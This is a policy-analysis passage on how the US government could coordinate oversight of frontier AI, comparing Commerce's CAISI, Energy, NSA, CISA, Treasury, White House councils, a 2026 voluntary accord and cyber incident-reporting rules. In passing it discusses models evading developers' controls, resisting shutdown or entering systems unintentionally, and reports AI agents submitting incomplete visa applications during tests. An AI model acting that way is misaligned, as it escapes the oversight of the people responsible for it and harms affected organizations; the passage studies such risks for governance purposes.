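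This is fairly good evidence for a lead agency when each supporting agency already has power over part of the problem. In 1986 the agencies could block the sale of a pesticide or an unsafe food. In 2026 no federal agency had a comparable power to stop an AI developer from running a model that the developer couldn't control.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Before the 2008 crisis, regulators supervised banks, brokers and insurers separately, and none was responsible for monitoring whether one firm's failure could endanger the whole financial system. The insurer AIG had regulators, but they didn't stop it from making very large bets on mortgage debt. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to find such risks. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main financial regulators.

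The council's one strong power is to designate a company other than a bank as a risk to the financial system, which puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The council also has several weak powers, such as recommending stricter rules to an existing regulator, which must adopt them or explain within 90 days why it won't. This duty is close to a required public reply, in Freeman and Rossi's terms.

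The strong power, designation, led to the main dispute. In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to designate the insurer MetLife. Roy Woodall cast the one vote against. He held the seat that Dodd-Frank reserves for an independent insurance expert, who is appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out the designation, finding that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fail and had ignored the costs of designation. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. By then the council had lifted the designations of two other companies, and it lifted the last one, Prudential's, that October.

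The council's weak power worked somewhat better in a dispute over money market funds, which the SEC regulates and investors treat almost like bank accounts. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, abandoned a reform because she lacked the votes on the commission. The council published draft recommendations that November, and the SEC proposed a reform the next year and adopted one in 2014. The council had revived the reform effort without overruling the SEC. But the 2014 reform didn't prevent another run on the funds in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to step in.

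GAO concluded in 2016 that the council's powers did not match its mission of responding to threats, and suggested that Congress consider changing the law. A similar council for frontier AI would also lack inspectors. It could vote on which developers were dangerous, but its members would have no one to send to inspect them, whereas the financial regulators already had examiners inside banks and years of data.

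### Five candidates

Five parts of the government have a plausible claim to lead on frontier AI.

| Candidate | Expertise | Legal power over developers | Secrecy | Conflict with its main mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through CAISI | Experienced model testers, but few of them | Export controls, which CAISI does not run | Can publish results if allowed | Promotes American business |
| Energy Department | National laboratories, supercomputers, nuclear weapons | None over AI outside nuclear matters | Does both classified and open research | Works with AI companies on research |
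| NSA | Hacking and code-breaking | Judges which models count as covered, under a voluntary system | Keeps most of its work classified | Uses hacking tools itself |
| CISA | Defending and restoring networks | Can give binding orders only to federal civilian agencies | Shares warnings widely | Depends on companies' goodwill |
| Treasury | Finance and sanctions | Sanctions and review of foreign investment | Holds confidential company data | Wants growth and calm markets |

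The NSA has the deepest cyber expertise and clearances to match, but some officials told Gold that its rules for handling sensitive information would complicate testing. A more awkward problem is that the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which buys AI models. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift safeguards against military use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A court later ruled against the designation, though a related case was pending. A developer might hesitate to show its internal models to an agency whose parent department had punished a competitor over safeguards.

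Under Rep. Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, Commerce would write the rules in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, and the NSA would review the models, according to MeriTalk. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, which would give a supporting agency something close to a veto. But the reviews would cover cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, so a model that resisted shutdown without adding to any of those dangers could pass.

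The Energy Department is the strongest alternative to Commerce. It has long experience with dangerous technology, and its laboratories employ thousands of scientists with clearances. According to Transformer, some House members have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department to avoid the conflict with Commerce's job of promoting growth. Energy would have a smaller version of the same conflict, since it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It would also need time to build a team that studies whether models evade control.

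CISA would be a good supporting agency but a poor lead, because it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and its authority is mostly over federal networks. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one bill to recruit AI specialists for CISA and another, the ROOT CAUSE Act, that would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board there. The board would find the causes of major incidents but would have no regulatory power, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. Learning from incidents is the government's largest gap, and the board would help fill it whichever agency led.

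Treasury was the most influential agency in the spring of 2026, but its influence came from Bessent himself. His successor might have no interest in AI, and the department has no team of model testers.

The Commerce Department is the most practical lead agency for now, because it already has the testers and the agreements with developers, and it is the only candidate that has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. But its testers and export controls are in different parts of the department, and it would need to connect them if it took the lead.

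### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Rep. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law is the most developed version of this approach. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25 by a vote of 29 to 0. The June 16 text, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would keep the center inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would test American and foreign models, make voluntary agreements with developers and support voluntary standards.

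One clause seems to respond to the White House keeping CAISI out of interagency meetings in May. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. A court would probably be reluctant to enforce invitations to White House meetings, but members of Congress could at least say that the White House had broken the law.

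The rest of the text gives the center very little leverage. The director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the science office and the intelligence agencies, but those agencies would not have to consult the director or respond to a finding. The center would not have to publish its evaluations, so officials could still pressure it to keep quiet, as they did in June. The bill would give the director no power to make or enforce rules, and the whole section would expire after five years.

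The confidentiality clause could do more harm than any of these. Under it, no federal, state or local government could regulate a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. This would encourage companies to share information. But if records a company gave the center showed that a model was evading its controls, Commerce apparently couldn't use them to justify an order.

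The listed threats mostly involve misuse and theft, such as jailbreaks, tampering and data leaks. The House Science Committee brought the bill closer to covering loss of control with two amendments, recorded in its *Full Committee Markup*. One calls for standards for AI agents, and the other has the center assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

Money was the main disagreement. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Obernolte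 also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on technical experts the center could hire outside normal federal pay rules.

The Commerce secretary "may" study moving CAISI but is not required to. The study would consider only moving the center elsewhere within Commerce or making it a separate agency there. Lawmakers interested in moving it to the Energy Department would have to request a separate study.

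The bill came from the larger Great American AI Act draft, which would also pair CAISI with CISA on the security of open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the pieces had reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

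### Whether a lead can do more than convene

The main objection to this approach is that a lead agency without a budget or legal power can only convene the others. The power-line case supports this objection, since the Department of Energy had a mandate from Congress and a signed agreement but still couldn't change how the other agencies worked. CAISI's record in 2026 is weaker evidence for it, because the White House was working against the center.

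Defenders reply that a lead agency preserves expertise and can start work sooner than a new regulator. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, found that an office inside an existing department would avoid the cost and delay of building an agency and could use the department's legal powers. The memo also warned that the department would steer the office toward its older missions and that other agencies might not see the office as neutral.

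A lead agency can begin testing and sharing information quickly, but binding decisions take much longer because the lead has to develop criteria that will survive in court. Obernolte's bill would set up the center within 60 days and require a director within three months, while most of the SAFE Act's measures would wait 18 months. But CAISI already exists, so the center would mostly continue CAISI's current work. The Financial Stability Oversight Council first met about ten weeks after Dodd-Frank became law but took almost three years to designate its first nonbank companies.

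The argument about expertise is weak for hospital and bank regulators, who can't judge whether an AI laboratory can contain its own model. The expertise worth preserving is the NSA's on hacking and the Energy Department laboratories' on nuclear weapons, and moving those experts into a new agency would cost more than borrowing them. Including experts doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to them, as Woodall's lone dissent on MetLife showed. Coordination also takes staff. Assigning one full-time employee to work with each of the five offices and groups named in Obernolte's bill would occupy a sixth of CAISI's staff.

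Congress could answer much of the objection without creating a new agency. It could require developers to give the lead agency access to their internal models, and let the lead order a temporary halt in an emergency and consult the other agencies afterward. It could also require any department that rejects one of the lead's safety findings to explain why in writing by a deadline, with a classified version where necessary. Freeman and Rossi recommend written replies because they make another agency's advice harder to dismiss.

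To developers, a lead agency with those powers would seem much like a single regulator. Inside the government, however, the NSA, the Department of Energy and CISA would keep their own budgets and legal powers and could go on checking the lead agency's work.

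## Coordination from the White House

A lead agency has to persuade departments of equal rank, while presidential staff can call any department to a meeting in the president's name and take unresolved disputes to him. But the staff usually can't order a company to do anything.

### Who convenes, and how a dispute reaches the president

The National Security Council (NSC) is one of two White House bodies that are natural places to coordinate AI policy. Congress created it in section 101 of the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policies related to national security. The president chairs it, and the law also gives seats to the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, attends only by invitation.

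The National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976 created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its director, who needs Senate confirmation, advises the president on science and helps the White House budget office review research spending. A law passed at the start of 2021 required the director to set up an office to coordinate federal AI research. OSTP runs the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level group that President Clinton created by executive order in 1993. The council has had a committee on AI since 2018, but the committee's charter concentrates on making federal AI research more effective. Neither OSTP's statute nor the National Security Council's gives its staff any power over companies.

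A president can also name someone, informally called a "czar", to coordinate one subject across the government. A few czars run offices that Congress created, such as the drug czar and the National Cyber Director. Most rely only on the president's instructions for their authority.

Suppose the NSA wants to delay a model's release and Commerce doesn't. An NSC staff member would first convene a committee of assistant secretaries from the departments concerned. If they couldn't agree, the question would go to a committee of deputy secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries in a committee chaired by the national security adviser, and finally to the president. President George H. W. Bush set up this basic structure in 1989 and his successors have kept it. The committees generally work by consensus, so a department that cares enough can push almost any question up a level. That makes routine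 business slow, but in a crisis the White House can take a question through every level in a day.

The ladder's main benefit is that officials who know the subject get a hearing before the president decides. The administration's action against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 began with a telephone call from Amazon's chief executive, and CAISI's testers had little influence on the process.

### Budgets and access

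A coordinator can influence departments mainly through money and the president's attention. Agencies send their budget requests to the White House budget office each September, and it returns its decisions around the end of November. If the budget office backs the coordinator, it can move money toward model testing before Congress sees the request.

Congress gave the drug czar a stronger version of this power. The czar must certify whether each agency's drug budget is adequate, and in 1997 Barry McCaffrey refused to certify the Pentagon's. He quarreled publicly with the defense secretary before the two sides compromised on an increase. The National Cyber Director also reviews agency budgets, but no law assigns an AI coordinator to do so.

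Access to the president matters because departments will compromise with someone who speaks for him. In 2009 Carol Browner, President Obama's adviser on energy and climate, brokered a deal on car emissions among the carmakers, California and two federal agencies. Jody Freeman, whose work with Rossi on shared regulation appears above, worked on it from the White House. The carmakers had a strong reason to bargain because the Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that greenhouse gases fell under the Clean Air Act, and California wanted to impose its own standards. Browner's staff could arrange a settlement because the agencies could regulate if the talks failed. A White House official negotiating with AI developers in 2026 had no comparable rule to fall back on.

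### Where it is weak

White House staffs are small. A 2016 law limits the NSC's policy staff, which covers all national security issues, to 200 people. OSTP receives roughly $8 million a year, about half of CAISI's budget, and borrows many of its staff from other agencies. Borrowed staff can leave quickly. The Bulwark opinion piece *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* describes how Bill Pulte, the acting Director of National Intelligence in June 2026, sent dozens of borrowed staff back to their home agencies in his first week.

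The people in charge also change often. Trump had four national security advisers in his first term, and in May 2025 his White House put more than 100 NSC staff on leave in one day. Expertise in a narrow subject is especially easy to lose this way, as when a 2018 reorganization eliminated the NSC's biodefense office.

Congress has trouble questioning presidential staff. The Senate doesn't confirm the national security adviser or most czars, and presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides can't be forced to testify. In 2004 the White House at first refused to let Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, testify in public before the 9/11 Commission, and relented only under heavy pressure. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the NSC's records. OSTP is more open, since its director regularly testifies and the act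 covers its records.

White House staff have no regulatory power, so they can only ask companies to cooperate, as ONCD and OSTP did when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A company can challenge an order in court, but it has little to challenge once it has agreed to a request. Informal pressure can therefore be faster than regulation but harder to correct.

White House coordination also depends on what one president wants. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release. By the end of September, with no change in the law, the White House "apparently went in the other direction," as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) puts it, and endorsed self-policing.

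### The Year 2000 council

The usual example of successful White House coordination is the effort to fix the Year 2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. In February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and brought John Koskinen out of retirement to chair it. Koskinen had recently been the budget office's deputy director for management, so he knew which agencies were struggling and who controlled their money.

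The council brought together more than 30 agencies, but Koskinen kept its own staff small. Each agency worked with the industry it knew best. The Energy Department, for example, dealt with the power companies through their reliability council, and bank regulators examined banks and took formal action against some that fell behind. The budget office collected progress reports every quarter and set March 31, 1999 as the deadline for repairing the government's most important systems. Rep. Stephen Horn, a California Republican, gave the agencies public grades, several of them failing. Congress appropriated more than $3 billion in emergency money and passed a law in October 1998 that limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness.

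In the spring of 1997, about 21% of the most important federal computer systems were ready for the year 2000. That rose to 92% by the March 1999 deadline and above 99% by the end of the year. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, although a Pentagon system that processed satellite intelligence failed and took a few days to restore fully.

The figures on federal systems are good evidence that a coordinator with few staff can get agencies to finish a job, even if the danger was smaller than it seemed. The federal government alone spent more than $8 billion, and skeptics may be right that some of the total spending was unnecessary, since countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

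Koskinen's job was easier because he had a fixed deadline that nobody could lobby to postpone, and engineers knew what the fault was and how to repair it. Companies also wanted the repairs, because a bank or power plant with an unrepaired computer would be the first to suffer. Loss of control of an AI system, by contrast, has no fixed date, and researchers disagree about how to detect the fault, let alone fix it. A developer that holds back a model to make it safer may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

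### A part-time czar and a voluntary accord

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, as his first AI czar, to advise on both AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked part-time as a special government employee, a status for people who expect to work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365. That let him stay at his venture capital firm, though he needed ethics waivers because of his investments. A part-time adviser can shape policy but is badly placed to settle daily disputes among departments.

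Sacks gave up the post in March 2026 and, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He kept much of his influence and helped shape the June decision on Fable. Nobody held the title of AI czar for about six months, during which Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick competed over who would test and approve models.

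On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and an order he signed that day told federal agencies to adopt it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

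1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
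4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them.

The first layer covers loss of control better than Executive Order 14409 did, because it starts during training and concerns what a model does on its own, but its enforcement is much weaker. There are no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The auditor works for the company and reports to its board, so the government might not learn of a failed audit. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

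Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden White House collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, but the average company earned only about half the possible points, and scores for protecting models against theft were especially low. Some companies may have done better than their scores suggest, because a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would still score badly.

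The accord's first dates came out of a December 3 meeting between officials and the six companies. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they shouldn't enter. Hashim and colleagues write that the White House task force set this deadline, while the White House statement presents it as something the companies agreed to. The wording on the board committees is softer, since companies only "will aim to" have them meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but probably not to decide what the auditor should measure, because many of the methods for testing severe risks don't exist yet.

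### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4. Four tech industry representatives told Politico that the industry had received no broad notice, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. The force's chair, Jay Clayton, is a former Wall Street lawyer and SEC head who had been Director of National Intelligence only since July. He has no background in the tech industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). His three vice chairs also run or help run other parts of the government. They agreed on how to divide the work at their first meeting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

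| Leader | Other post | Task in the force | What the other post allows against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the accord, with Sean Cairncross | Nothing directly, since the director coordinates government agencies |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response | Pressure through Pentagon contracts |
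| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | Nothing |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility | Cases against unfair or deceptive practices |

None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which tests AI models and administers export controls. Members include officials from the NSA and the health department, and Rice and Sacks advise from outside. Everyone reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. One advantage over an ordinary czar is that Congress can summon the leaders more easily, because the Senate has confirmed all four to their other posts, though intelligence directors often testify behind closed doors.

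The charter asks for measures to improve how the government and private companies prepare for and respond to threats. It also requires a report on AI risks that covers civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The force must review how laboratories tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks and, according to Hindustan Times, consider whether the law should require such notices. The charter places ultimate responsibility for a model's risks on the laboratory that built it.

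The force also has a promotional job, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. In his post, Trump asked it to make sure America leads the world in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because a country that leads can deal with the dangers better. This argument is reasonable for threats from foreign adversaries but weaker for loss of control, where moving faster can itself raise the risk.

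The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started its 120 days, so the report is due around February 12, 2027. The meeting also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". The third subject is the closest the task force has come to studying loss of control. Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study. Sacks has supported AI executives who want to slow down, writing that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", but he is still an investor and would be judging an industry he knows through investing.

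The White House account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In a television interview three days earlier, Kupor had suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord does not let the government check compliance, so Kupor's idea would need either the companies' consent or a statute.

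### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up a parallel body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, under a memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche signed on October 13 and the department announced on November 5. Its main jobs are to organize the department's criminal and civil AI cases, sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and serve as the main contact with Clayton's force. Two senior department officials lead it, and the FBI, the National Security Division and several other divisions each send a representative.

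It also took over the staff and cases of a group that the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. The memorandum behind that group, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), criticized state regulation for creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". So the same office works to police AI and to strike down state rules, some of which deal with the same dangers.

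If the new task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip notification if public safety is at immediate risk or they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. According to the National Law Review (2026), notification isn't the same as approval, but it tends to slow investigations anyway and gives companies' lawyers another official to lobby.

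The memorandum mostly concerns people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It also mentions companies engaged in unlawful conduct, which could include a developer. But a developer whose model broke into a network on its own would still be hard to prosecute. The promised guidance on how prosecutors judge a company's compliance program is probably more relevant, because it would give developers a reason to keep good internal controls.

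### The "cop on the beat" and the skeptics

Clayton made the strongest public claim for the force on October 17, when he said, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). His example was Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organizations fix their systems and to prevent a repeat. Earlier that week, the force's leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

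No federal law requires a developer to report an incident of this kind, so agencies have no reporting duty to enforce. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing. The commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has sued firms that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary privacy agreement between the United States and Europe. It might bring a similar case against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it, but someone would first have to discover the violation, and the audits are private.

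The task force could recommend a firmer measure that doesn't need Congress to act. A president could try to require incident reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did with reports on training runs, although companies might challenge the order in court and the next president could revoke it.

Rep. Lori Trahan made a similar objection, telling CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy with authorization from Congress. Rep. Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or amount to a public relations exercise. Both have their own bills to promote, but Trahan is right about durability. Gottheimer's question is harder to answer before the report appears. In two months the force got the six companies to accept dates for hiring auditors, which went further than the accord. Whether the companies meet those dates will be an early test of voluntary promises.

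When the 120 days end, Wiles can extend the force or transfer its work to another agency. If she does neither, the officials following up on the accord will stop doing so about two weeks after the companies' January deadlines.

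## Who coordinates cybersecurity in ordinary times

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates the departments that protect American computer networks. It exists by statute, so it could not disappear without a vote in Congress, as Clayton's task force could in February 2027. Cybersecurity is therefore the best available test of whether a permanent White House coordinator does better than a temporary one. ONCD also took part in the 2026 dispute over who should test AI models.

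### CISA, sector agencies and regulators

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has the broadest job. It defends civilian federal networks and advises nearly everyone else. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 created CISA from one of the department's directorates, but it mostly reorganized existing work and gave the agency little new power over companies. CISA publishes warnings, runs exercises and helps victims of attacks when they ask.

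CISA has more authority over the government's own networks. It can issue "binding operational directives", which order civilian agencies to fix particular weaknesses, but it has trouble enforcing them. A December 2024 directive set three deadlines for securing cloud software. Of 102 civilian agencies, 40 missed the first deadline, 53 the second and 88 the last, in June 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*. CISA reported the results to the White House budget office each time. The department's inspector general found that CISA had no legal power to make the agencies comply, and therefore made no recommendations.

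Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and health care, and assigns each a department, called a sector agency, to work with its companies. President Biden set out the current version in National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024, which replaced a 2013 directive and made CISA the national coordinator for all the sectors. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum and other infrastructure policies, but the basic arrangement seems to have survived. In November 2026 CISA official Chris Butera still called the agency the "national coordinator", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026), and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) still cited the memorandum for its list of sectors.

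CISA is also the sector agency for eight of the 16 sectors, including information technology. Frontier AI developers fit best in that sector, so CISA is the closest thing they have to a sector agency. The role does not give CISA the power to inspect developers or give them orders.

Regulators keep their own rules, and some departments do both jobs. The health department, for example, advises hospitals on cyber threats and enforces the federal rules that protect patients' records. A sector agency without a suitable statute is in a much weaker position. In March 2023 the EPA, the sector agency for water, told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems, relying on an existing drinking-water law. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the instruction in court. A federal appeals court paused it that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

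### From a White House job to an office in law

In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, eliminated the job of White House cybersecurity coordinator. His staff described the change as streamlining. No statute protected the job, so Bolton needed no approval from outside the White House.

Three months later Congress used the annual defense act to create the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts led by Sen. Angus King and Rep. Mike Gallagher. Its March 2020 report called for a National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President. MeriTalk reported that King and Gallagher were also among the members of Congress who asked GAO to audit the government's leadership on cybersecurity. That September, GAO likewise urged Congress to consider a White House leader for cybersecurity.

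Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defense act for fiscal 2021. Trump vetoed the act over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. A separate bill to create the office would have been very unlikely to win a two-thirds majority. Congress could create an AI office the same way, because it passes a defense act every year and members rarely want to vote against it.

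The law gives the national cyber director many duties but very little power to command. According to the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director*, the director advises the president, leads the coordination of national cyber strategy, monitors how well agencies carry it out and leads planning for the response to major attacks. The director also reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads on whether they fit the strategy but, unlike the drug czar, doesn't certify them.

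The director may issue rules, but only those needed for the office's functions. Those functions are advice and coordination, so the director can't set a security standard for a bank or a power company. The law also leaves every department head's authority unchanged and bars the director from directing criminal investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. The director can bring CISA and the FBI together to write a plan, for instance, but can't order either agency to follow it.

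The office may employ up to 75 people outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, five times as many as Obernolte's bill would allow CAISI. It may also borrow staff from other agencies for up to three years. Its first director, Chris Inglis, took office in July 2021, but Congress didn't provide its first real budget, $21 million, until that November.

### Two audits, before and after

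GAO audited the national cyber strategy before and after Congress created the office, using the same six criteria both times, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) identified 23 federal entities with a role in national cybersecurity and found it unclear who led them. The plan accompanying Trump's 2018 strategy divided the work into 191 activities and named a lead agency for each, but it lacked goals and timelines for 46 of them and didn't identify the resources needed for 160. NSC staff told GAO that one of their senior directors had taken over the former cybersecurity coordinator's duties, but they didn't describe those duties. The government never published the plan, so outsiders couldn't tell which agencies were behind.

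GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews the strategy that the Biden White House issued in March 2023 and the plan that ONCD published that July.

| GAO's criterion | 2018 strategy and 2019 plan | 2023 strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Met | Met |
| Roles and coordination | Met | Met |
| Fit with other strategies | Met | Met |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Not fully | Met |
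| Goals and performance measures | Not fully | Partly |
| Resources and costs | Not fully | Partly |

On GAO's scale, the gain was one criterion out of six. But the new plan was public, and it gave each initiative a responsible agency and a completion date. In May 2024 the White House reported that agencies had finished 33 of the 36 initiatives due by then. That is a good rate, but the office was assessing its own plan, and "finished" often meant that an agency had published a document.

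ONCD and GAO disagreed about the two remaining weaknesses, the lack of outcome measures and of cost estimates. ONCD staff told GAO that measuring outcomes wasn't realistic yet. GAO replied that the Treasury already collected figures on ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, and that the incidents reported for 2021 came to about $886 million. ONCD accepted the recommendation to measure outcomes but had not carried it out by August 2025. It rejected GAO's other recommendation, to estimate the cost of the main initiatives, saying that the White House budget office restricts agencies from disclosing future budget plans.

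These audits are useful evidence about planning but weak evidence about security, because GAO graded documents, and a better document doesn't prove that networks became safer. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the new office from that of the new president, since Biden's White House might have written a better strategy without the office. CSC 2.0 (2025) was more positive. It credited Congress and the White House with stronger institutions and closer work among agencies, but it was judging the results of recommendations made by its own predecessor, the Solarium Commission.

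### The overlap in incident reporting

Incident reporting is a more concrete test of coordination, because the rules can be counted. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several agencies, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline.

| Who receives the report | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Security Administration | Operators of critical pipelines | 24 hours |
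| Federal bank regulators | Banks | 36 hours |
| Defense Department | Contractors holding certain military information | 72 hours |
| SEC | Companies with publicly traded stock | Four business days after deciding the incident is material |
| Health department | Hospitals and health insurers | Up to 60 days for a large breach of patient records |

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies had 45 active cyber incident reporting requirements and that seven more were on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). Robert Silvers, the official in charge, said that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization". The department drew on the leaders of 33 departments and agencies, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues' *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent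 Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). It proposed common definitions and procedures, and fewer duplicate rules.

The number of requirements remaining in 2026 is uncertain because the 2023 count is still the one usually cited, but it has probably not fallen much. The SEC's four-day rule took effect in December 2023, and in March 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was still exploring whether the reporting rules needed an overhaul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Streamlining was a main goal of the national strategy the administration had released three days earlier. In September 2025 and again in June 2026, auditors working on GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* asked ONCD about its plans to harmonize cyber rules.

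Congress had tried to fix the problem in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act requires covered companies to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It also set up the council, led by Homeland Security, that produced the 2023 count. If a company ignores the rule, CISA can issue a subpoena and refer the case to the Justice Department.

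These duties can't begin until CISA finishes the rule that defines them. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower rule that overlapped less with existing ones. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, and the rule was still there on November 11. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

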